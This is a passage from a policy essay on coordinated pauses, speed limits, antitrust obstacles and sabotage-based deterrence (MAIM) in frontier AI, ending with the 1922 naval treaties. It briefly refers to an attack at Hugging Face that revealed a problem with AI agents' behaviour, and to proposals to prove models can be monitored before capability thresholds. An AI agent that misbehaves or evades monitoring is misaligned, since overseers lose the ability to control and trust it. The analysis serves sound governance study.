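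During the pause, the first developer would isolate the model, find out why it failed and add safeguards. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming work might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause. Suppose companies agree that a model fails if it breaks into a simulated power grid in more than 50% of attempts. Company A's model breaks in 60% of the time, so A stops, and B and C stop work on similar models that have never failed a test. If work can resume only once A's figure is below 30%, A can't restart after a small fix that lowers it to 49%.

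Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail and which models count as similar. B could carry on with a slightly different design if similarity is defined narrowly, but a single failure could stop the whole industry if it is defined broadly. The duty to restrict access also conflicts with open weights, because developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Alaga and Schuett therefore want participants to keep the weights of frontier models private, which most leading Chinese developers do not do.

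They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to make companies pause.

| Version | Who tells other developers | Who decides when work resumes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers publish test results | Each developer | Only public pressure holds companies to it |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The developers together | A company can pay the contractual penalty and carry on |
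| Mutual auditor | The auditor they share | The auditor | Companies must trust one body with very costly decisions |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Voluntary pausing is also weak because developers can run their own tests in ways that keep their models below the danger line. A contract would make breaches more expensive, especially if the penalty rose with a company's revenue, but Alaga and Schuett doubt that companies would sign such a contract. Cloud providers could also refuse to supply computing power during a pause. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone, but they think governments should eventually make pausing compulsory.

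In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could act as the mutual auditor, ARC Evals, since renamed METR. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the industry has moved some way towards this version. But the arrangements those companies have announced do not require either to pause after a failure at the other.

Companies could also misuse the trigger for a pause. A leader might falsely report a danger to hold up its competitors, and a laggard might seek a pause to catch up. Open test methods and protection for whistleblowers would make such misuse riskier. A pause can also end in a sudden jump in capabilities if developers keep improving their algorithms on small models and then regain the use of all their computers.

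*Response to Coordinated pausing*, a sympathetic blog post, argues that developers worried about falling behind would need a clearer explanation of why pausing is worth what they would give up. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in preparing for a joint response because it costs them a lot and benefits everyone only a little. He recommends that they make commitments in advance and agree on shared procedures and a permanent place to coordinate, as other industries do for nuclear accidents and pandemics.

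After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, and Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Coordinated pausing rests on similar reasoning. But the attack revealed a problem with the agents' behavior as well as their capabilities, so a scheme triggered only by tests of dangerous capabilities might have let the other companies continue.

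### The proposals of 2026

More than three years before its latest proposal, OpenAI raised the possibility of a joint speed limit in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). An agreement backed by an international organisation would limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. If the limit were seven points a year on Epoch AI's index, half the recent rate, a model that gained four points would use up more than half of a year's allowance. But a developer doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it, so it could break such a limit by accident.

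In his September essay, Amodei asked frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but he did not specify a rate. The essay linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier developers. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

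*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of what companies might agree to under his plan. If a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified alignment checks before developing it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use, the kinds of training they do or their use of AI to improve AI.

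In his November essay, Amodei turned some of these ideas into principles for a US law. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend the period and that safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction from running out of control.

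He would also let the government block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, which would miss advances from better algorithms. But Diario TI notes that he gives no values for the thresholds. An agency such as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US government, would set them. CAISSI gets about $10 million a year, around an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It would probably need much more money to judge the strongest models of several companies.

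Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop later models, except for safety work. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI also proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could monitor their models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. This develops an idea in Pachocki's November essay. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence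 to preserve human control* (2026), the essay called on developers to agree on how monitoring must improve before each step.

In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, points out that the missing details include who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

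In June, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The table compares the proposals on these points and on how they would treat companies that break the rules or have fallen behind.

| Proposal | Trigger | Measure | Judge | Penalty | Laggards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing with a mutual auditor | A model fails a test | Dangerous-capability tests | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract | Pause only if their models are similar |
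| Amodei's waiting period | A company trains a much more capable model | 60 to 90 days | A government agency could extend it | Legal enforcement | Smaller companies exempt |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model passes a threshold without enough safety progress | Thresholds still to be set | A government agency | The government blocks training or deployment | Smaller companies exempt |
| Anthropic's trial | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Anthropic | None announced | Unaffected |
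| OpenAI's standards | A model is about to pass a threshold | Perplexity and other tests, with monitoring first | Not named | Not named | Can improve until they reach the threshold |

The proposals would affect developers' relative positions differently. A limit on AI capability stops the leader first, while its rivals keep improving until they reach the same level. A waiting period slows every developer it covers, so it changes their positions less. But if it covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's trial does, a close second could match the leader's model and use its own without waiting. A lead of a few weeks could then disappear during a single waiting period.

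### How much a 90-day wait slows development

The effect of a wait depends on how much a developer's progress relies on its newest model. Suppose a developer normally takes 180 days to get from one model to the next, and the newest model helps throughout. If all the work depended on that model, a 90-day wait would stop everything, so each generation would take 270 days and progress would be a third slower.

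In practice, people and older models would continue working during the wait. Let d be the share of normal progress that stops when the newest model is unavailable, and let W be the length of the wait in days. The developer loses d × W days of progress, so each generation takes

180 + d × W days.

| Share of progress that depends on the newest model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
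| All | 194 days | 240 days | 270 days |
| Half | 187 days | 210 days | 225 days |
| One fifth | 183 days | 192 days | 198 days |

If only a fifth of progress depends on the newest model, a 90-day wait adds 18 days to a generation and slows progress by about 9%. Anthropic's 14-day trial would add about three days.

Outsiders don't know the real value of d, which depends on how much faster the new model makes the work than the old one did. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, but this figure isn't enough to determine d, because the previous version of Claude could write much of that code during a wait.

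The limit would have a larger effect if AI systems began to build their successors very quickly. Suppose a developer took 30 days to build each generation and depended entirely on its newest model to do so. A 90-day wait would lengthen each generation to 120 days and cut the pace by three quarters. However short training became, the developer could complete no more than about four generations a year, compared with about 26 under a 14-day wait. A 90-day wait might therefore slow today's development only modestly and still prevent a runaway acceleration.

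Developers could weaken the limit by making each new model a larger advance, since the wait limits the number of advances but not their size. They could also train a series of slightly better models, none of them capable enough to trigger the wait, or use an unfinished model for research before declaring its training complete. They could also exploit the exemption for safety work, since some safety techniques make models more capable. Alaga and Schuett raise this problem for pauses and suggest limiting the computing power and data available for safety research. Because this would happen inside the company, rivals would need embedded evaluators or inspectors to check it.

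### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

Competition law exists partly to stop rival companies from agreeing to produce less. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some as illegal per se, whatever their justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, and Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause as an output restriction.

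Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition between engineers would endanger the public. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state governments.

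By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, a lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. It claims that such an agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation is not evidence that the companies made an agreement, and endorsing something on social media is far from signing a contract. Still, companies may now be more cautious about making their promises conditional on one another's.

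Each version of coordinated pausing carries a different legal risk. A company that pauses by itself has made no agreement, so it faces little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A pausing contract between competitors carries the most risk. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, but a failure at one company would still reduce another's output. Felstead points out that commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause more effective but also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

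Some lawyers think careful design could solve much of the antitrust problem. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophe promote competition and that the law protects restrictions necessary to a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the site that the companies had hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight similarly advises that an agreement to fund safety research jointly, while each company sets its own timetable, would look very different to a court.

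Companies that share a safety standard can get into legal trouble if they agree not to exceed it. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed to do no more than the law required. AI companies that agreed on minimum safeguards would have to leave each other free to adopt better ones.

### What permission could cover

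Congress could remove most of the legal risk by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but thinks it is unlikely to happen soon. Congress could also exempt certain agreements. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some joint ventures more favourable treatment, but Holland & Knight says it offers only partial protection.

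Government agencies can give companies guidance, and the Justice Department can tell them in a business-review letter whether it expects to challenge a particular plan. Both are weaker than an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that guidance affects how agencies enforce the law and may persuade courts, but does not stop private lawsuits or state cases. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Companies could rely on similar guidance when warning one another about a dangerous model, but it would not necessarily cover an agreement on the pace of development.

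Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, but Amodei described his own request as "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption.

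Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

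These assurances apply much more clearly to safety discussions than to a joint slowdown. Lehane, OpenAI's lobbyist, may well be right that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can talk about safety without a waiver, but none of the officials said the three companies could agree to delay their next models.

### What governments have said about slowing down

The Trump administration has shown little interest in compulsory limits. In September the president wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Earlier that month a White House official said the United States would press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Trump's later talk of "joint guardrails" with China and the voluntary White House Accord suggest some flexibility, but neither limits the pace of development.

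Congress may be more open to a law. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, expects a new debate on AI rules when the next Congress meets in January. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says that the new Democratic majority improves the chances of legislation but that Trump could veto it.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further than a speed limit, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also cites safety experts who think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Their objection has some merit, because a developer that waits 90 days can still build a system nobody can control. Amodei answers that blocking unsafe models would prevent this, but blocking them depends on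 thresholds that nobody has yet set.

China's position on slowing down is less clear. Xi's reported remarks in November were about security risks and human control of AI, and a government can take both seriously without agreeing to a slower pace. Chan says Chinese policy puts spreading AI through the economy ahead of building human-level general intelligence, which suggests that Beijing might give up less by accepting a limit at the frontier than Washington assumes. But if the Chinese government wants to catch up, it has little reason to accept a limit that preserves the American lead.

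Britain is the most active supporter of an international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at the summit Britain hosts in November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists his principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and making the most of AI's benefits. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

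Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, says he has to deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. The timetable is another difficulty. If model generations take six months, developers will produce about two more before the summit, and Burnham has said the world cannot wait that long to act.

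### Who would gain from a slower race

Critics of pacing often argue that it would protect the companies asking for it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a start-up that makes AI video tools, argued similarly that regulation would let companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could block it.

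Amodei replies that his law would apply only to frontier companies, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal likewise exempted models below a high capability threshold. These exemptions protect most small companies, but a newcomer that reaches the frontier would suddenly face the same audits as much richer rivals. The objection is weaker against a waiting period, which deprives the leader of valuable time with its best model and requires little paperwork beyond showing that the company complied. An independent agency would also be better than a private agreement at preventing incumbents from using a safety rule against their competitors, although companies could still lobby the agency.

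Chinese catch-up is a more serious objection if only American companies slow down. Suppose both countries' developers need six months for each generation, China is seven months behind, and a 90-day wait makes each American generation take nine months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, they would catch up in 21 months. If only a fifth of American progress depended on the newest model, catching up would take more than six years. The wait therefore erodes the American lead fastest when the newest models speed up research the most, which is also when it does most to prevent a runaway acceleration.

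Chinese developers would probably slow down too, though, because slower leaders would give them less to copy. Alaga and Schuett argued in 2023 that pauses would not let China catch up, for three reasons: the pauses would be short, export controls limited China's supply of chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared their own government. DeepSeek's R1 and the Chinese models that followed have made the third reason much less convincing.

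The other two still have some force, and Amodei wants any American speed limit to come with controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. He supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which Amodei also backs for this purpose. Such controls would give the United States more time to slow down, but they could also make Beijing less willing to join a slowdown.

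## Deterring a jump by threatening sabotage

Joint pauses and speed limits work only if rivals agree to them. A state that can't get an agreement could instead threaten to damage any foreign project that comes close to a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which every state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

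### Why a state might sabotage a rival

Their premise is that no great power would accept a rival's sole control of superintelligence. The rival might use it to invent weapons that nobody could resist, and a promise to use it peacefully would reassure no one. If the rival lost control of it, other countries would be in danger too. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out full recursive self-improvement as the step most worth deterring, because it might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

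A worried state would start with espionage. If it found a threatening project, it could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder steps would give the rival a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, since they can spy on and disrupt one another's projects. But states can have these abilities without having a policy of using them. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, there are no visible signs yet of states threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects.

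Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to make this situation more stable. Governments would tell one another which kinds of project would provoke which responses, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

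A threat of sabotage deters a jump only if the state making it can detect the jump in time and has an attack that would work. Its rival must also believe the threat and expect to be better off holding back.

### Striking or waiting

A simple calculation shows when a state would carry out the threat. Suppose state A discovers that its rival B is trying to build superintelligence. If A does nothing, B gains a decisive lead with probability p, which costs A an amount L. If A strikes, the sabotage stops the project with probability s, but A has to expect retaliation that costs C on average. Waiting then costs A

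pL,

and striking costs

p(1 − s)L + C.

A does better by striking when psL is greater than C. In this example, L is 100, p is 60%, s is 50% and C is 20. That value of C could represent a one-in-five chance of a war as bad for A as losing the race. The table shows how A's choice changes when one of these values changes.

| Change | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
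| None | 60 | 50 | Strike |
| B's chance of success falls to 30% | 30 | 35 | Wait |
| Sabotage works only 25% of the time | 60 | 65 | Wait |
| Expected retaliation rises to 40 | 60 | 70 | Wait |

Now suppose A no longer knows for certain what B is doing, and only one in ten of B's large projects is a real bid for dominance. A's intelligence services raise the alarm for 80% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, 80 real bids and 90 harmless projects would set off an alarm, so only 47% of alarms would be correct. If a strike on a harmless project provokes the same retaliation, A loses an average of 34 by striking after an alarm and 28 by waiting, so it should wait. Striking is better only if more than two thirds of alarms are correct, and to reach that point A would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%.

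But if A thinks losing the race would be ten times as bad and expects the same retaliation, it does better to strike at every alarm, however unreliable. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because the belief that losing would be a catastrophe makes a state's threat of sabotage credible but also makes the state willing to attack on poor evidence.

### Seeing the jump in time

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would have good evidence of a rival's jump. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Arnold imagines American officials watching China stockpile advanced chips. They might conclude that China was pulling ahead when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service, or miss a real jump that came from a new model design. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from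 the Biden and Trump administrations, although the company published the model openly.

Secrecy would make both mistakes more likely. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it. Arnold adds that spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its research, so monitoring could raise tensions.

The speed of AI progress matters as much as the quality of the evidence. Suppose A improves its intelligence until an alarm is right 82% of the time, and one more month of investigation would settle whether the alarm is right. In the original example, A should investigate before striking unless there is more than a 45% chance that it will be too late to strike by the end of the month. If losing would be ten times as bad, that limit falls below 2%, so A would hardly ever wait to investigate.

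Arnold fears a spiral in which each state suspects that the other is about to strike and so has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also expect full recursive self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. The first reply is partly right, since a frightened government could attack even without a MAIM policy. But a declared policy of sabotage does not make the evidence any clearer, and it gives the other side another reason to hide its work.

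Inspections might show whether a rival has crossed a line, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage would help a state demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because the state would have to threaten its rival over that line to get the inspections it needs to know whether the rival has crossed it. This is less of a problem if governments can negotiate some access before a crisis, as the proposals for sharing data-centre lists suggest.

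### Where to draw the line

The point at which a rival's progress would justify sabotage is hard to define, and no government has said where it lies. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help as a clear reason to intervene. Abecassis objects that AI systems take over research gradually. A rival could advance in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has partly begun, developers are already approaching the point where a rival might intervene.

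Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could see these activities more easily and would have more time to react. But a state would have to give up much more AI development to avoid crossing the line, including work that threatens nobody. Abecassis later helped write the MIRI treaty draft, which takes this approach.

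Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by bringing down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks, and that an early, mild act of sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far.

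The example supports them only up to a point. Both sides would notice a blackout, but they might both be unable to tell when a research project had become a bid for dominance. Mild sabotage would also be a poor warning if the victim mistook it for an ordinary fault or blamed someone else.

### Whether sabotage would work

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state can rebuild damaged data centres or move its training elsewhere. It might also protect its facilities or spread the work across many sites. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project but not end it, partly because developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the attack. He reports that in two tabletop exercises on superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each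 other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but he had not seen an exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development.

Exercises of this kind are weak evidence because the organisers' assumptions largely determine how well sabotage works in them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, offers a little historical support for his view. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, even though it is among the best-known successes of its kind.

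Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is unusually easy to disrupt. It depends on expensive hardware in a few enormous buildings that are hard to put underground, and on fragile supply chains. Most developers also have weak security. A state could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would otherwise use to compete.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, at the think tank RAND, were much more sceptical in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Supporters and sceptics of deterrence by sabotage may be considering different aims. Damaging a few of the largest data centres could interrupt the next big training run, whereas ending a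 national AI programme would mean reaching far more sites and somehow dealing with the models it already had.

A delay can still be valuable. If B is six months from a decisive lead and sabotage sets it back a year, A has time to catch up or negotiate. In the calculation above, s is best read as the chance that the delay is long enough for A to do either. That chance will probably fall as better algorithms make projects smaller and easier to hide.

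### Whether the rival would believe the threat

A state can also deter an attack on its AI projects by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore fear the risk of nuclear war more than the risk of American domination. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to show that vague threats can deter, but it is also a reason to doubt that China would carry out a threat of its own.

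The ladder is meant to solve this problem. A state would not have to risk war at the start, and each step it took would make its threat of the next more believable. But its rival might respond to each step with one of its own. Rehman and colleagues warned that states would watch each other's AI work so anxiously, and be so unsure when the danger was real, that they could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A crisis channel might help states resolve some false alarms.

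A threat is also hard to believe if the state making it doesn't seem to fear the outcome it wants to prevent. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see AI competition as gradual and don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. This fits Chan's account of a policy focused on spreading AI through the economy. Chinese leaders may also think they can follow quickly or steal models, and so stay close enough behind to avoid domination.

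In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney estimated the chance that MAIM would work in practice. He assumed that the United States was ahead and broke the argument into three claims, each of which depends on the ones before it.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
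| China then delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, but they show that an argument can be unlikely as a whole even when each step looks likely.

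The total may be too low because it leaves out other countries. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it can't compete in AI by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove that danger.

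### Whether holding back would pay

A rival may carry on even if it believes the threat. Rehman and colleagues observed that a state that halts its programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. The state might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

The earlier figures show how large this problem can be. Suppose B values a decisive lead at 100 and knows that A will strike. B would succeed 60% of the time if left alone, and sabotage works half the time, so B still has a 30% chance of winning. Racing is therefore worth 30 to B, and halting is worth nothing. Let D be the damage that B expects from the strike beyond losing the project, W the reward for holding back, and V the value of winning. The threat deters B only if

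D + W > p(1 − s)V.

With these figures, the sum of D and W has to exceed 30. If sabotage worked 90% of the time, the sum would only have to exceed 6. A can make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening wider damage, but Abecassis warns that attacks on targets outside the AI project would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race despite the threat of sabotage. They argue that the threat would still slow such a state down, because it would have to spend money on protecting its project, and would steer it away from the riskiest methods. If the state ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also have better evidence of its intentions. The first two benefits are real, but the third is doubtful, because a state that protects its data centres could be planning to dominate everyone else or could simply have taken the threat seriously.

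Offering a larger reward is the safer way to change the rival's choice, and the most obvious reward is that the state making the threat will hold back too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects, and that the United States would be much less willing to back down if China kept racing. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope that deterrence will lead to agreements with inspections. Sabotage would then be a penalty for breaking a shared limit, and it would fall mainly on the state that broke it. This is a narrower and more convincing use of sabotage than trying to prevent a jump without any agreement.

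### When a state cannot answer a first strike

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept this standoff stable. Neither side had to strike first, because enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. A large enough lead in AI might leave the trailing state unable to respond, so that state would have to act before the lead was complete, and therefore before it could be sure of the danger.

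Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard, since it relies on stopping a project beforehand and not on retaliating afterwards. They are right about how MAIM works, but having to act beforehand also makes false alarms very dangerous, because a government has less room to doubt its first warning than it would if it could wait and retaliate after an attack.

How much this matters depends on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon, and that dozens of warheads might be left. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how advanced AI could help find hidden missile submarines, but also how it could protect them with decoys and false signals. If a state were confident that its nuclear forces would survive, it would have less to fear from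 falling behind in AI, and less reason to strike.

### Making a strike less tempting

Two later proposals from RAND are meant to give states that confidence. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. It would also harden its data centres and spread them out. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. It does not propose slowing AI progress.

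For a rival deciding whether to strike or wait, resilience makes a strike less attractive because it reduces both the chance that sabotage works and the loss from falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive and heavily protected race would instead cause panic. The disagreement is largely about how suddenly a decisive lead could appear. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. If full recursive self-improvement produced a decisive lead within months, promises and stronger defences might not be enough to stop a frightened rival from attacking.

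Resilience also has a cost for arms control, because data centres that are dispersed and hidden from attackers are harder for inspectors to find.

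## What the naval treaties of 1922 to 1938 show

From 1922 until the Second World War, the main naval powers limited battleships by treaty. Two of the treaties set out what a party could do if a country outside the limits built too much. The treaties are the fullest historical example of rivals agreeing in advance how to respond to one another's advances. However, battleships were much easier to find than a scattered network of data centres would be, because only a few large shipyards could build them and each ship took years.

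### The race before the treaties

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a clear capability jump. The ship had ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made older battleships look obsolete, including the dozens in Britain's own fleet. Germany could now compete without matching those older ships, and it began its first four ships of the new type in the summer of 1907.

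A false alarm sped up the naval race between Britain and Germany. By 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts faster than it had announced, so Britain ordered eight that year instead of four. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger order in cabinet, later wrote that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts.

Churchill took charge of the navy in 1911 and tried to arrange a pause in shipbuilding. In March 1912 he told Parliament that he expected Germany to start three capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) in 1913, and Britain to start five in reply. He offered to start none if Germany did the same. In October 1913 he offered to delay four British ships for a year if Germany delayed two. Germany accepted neither "naval holiday".

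The terms of the building holiday were simple, and each country could have seen whether the other had begun a ship. But Germany had little to gain, because a holiday would have preserved Britain's lead without restraining France or Russia, which Germany also had to consider. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 29 of the new capital ships and Germany had 17.

### The Washington bargain

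By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new fleets. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington that November by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, some of them still under construction. He also named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped. Japan was asking for 70% of American strength, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams, so Hughes learned during the talks that it would settle for 60%.

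In February 1922, five powers signed a treaty that limited the total tonnage of each of their fleets (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| British Empire | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
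| Italy | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |

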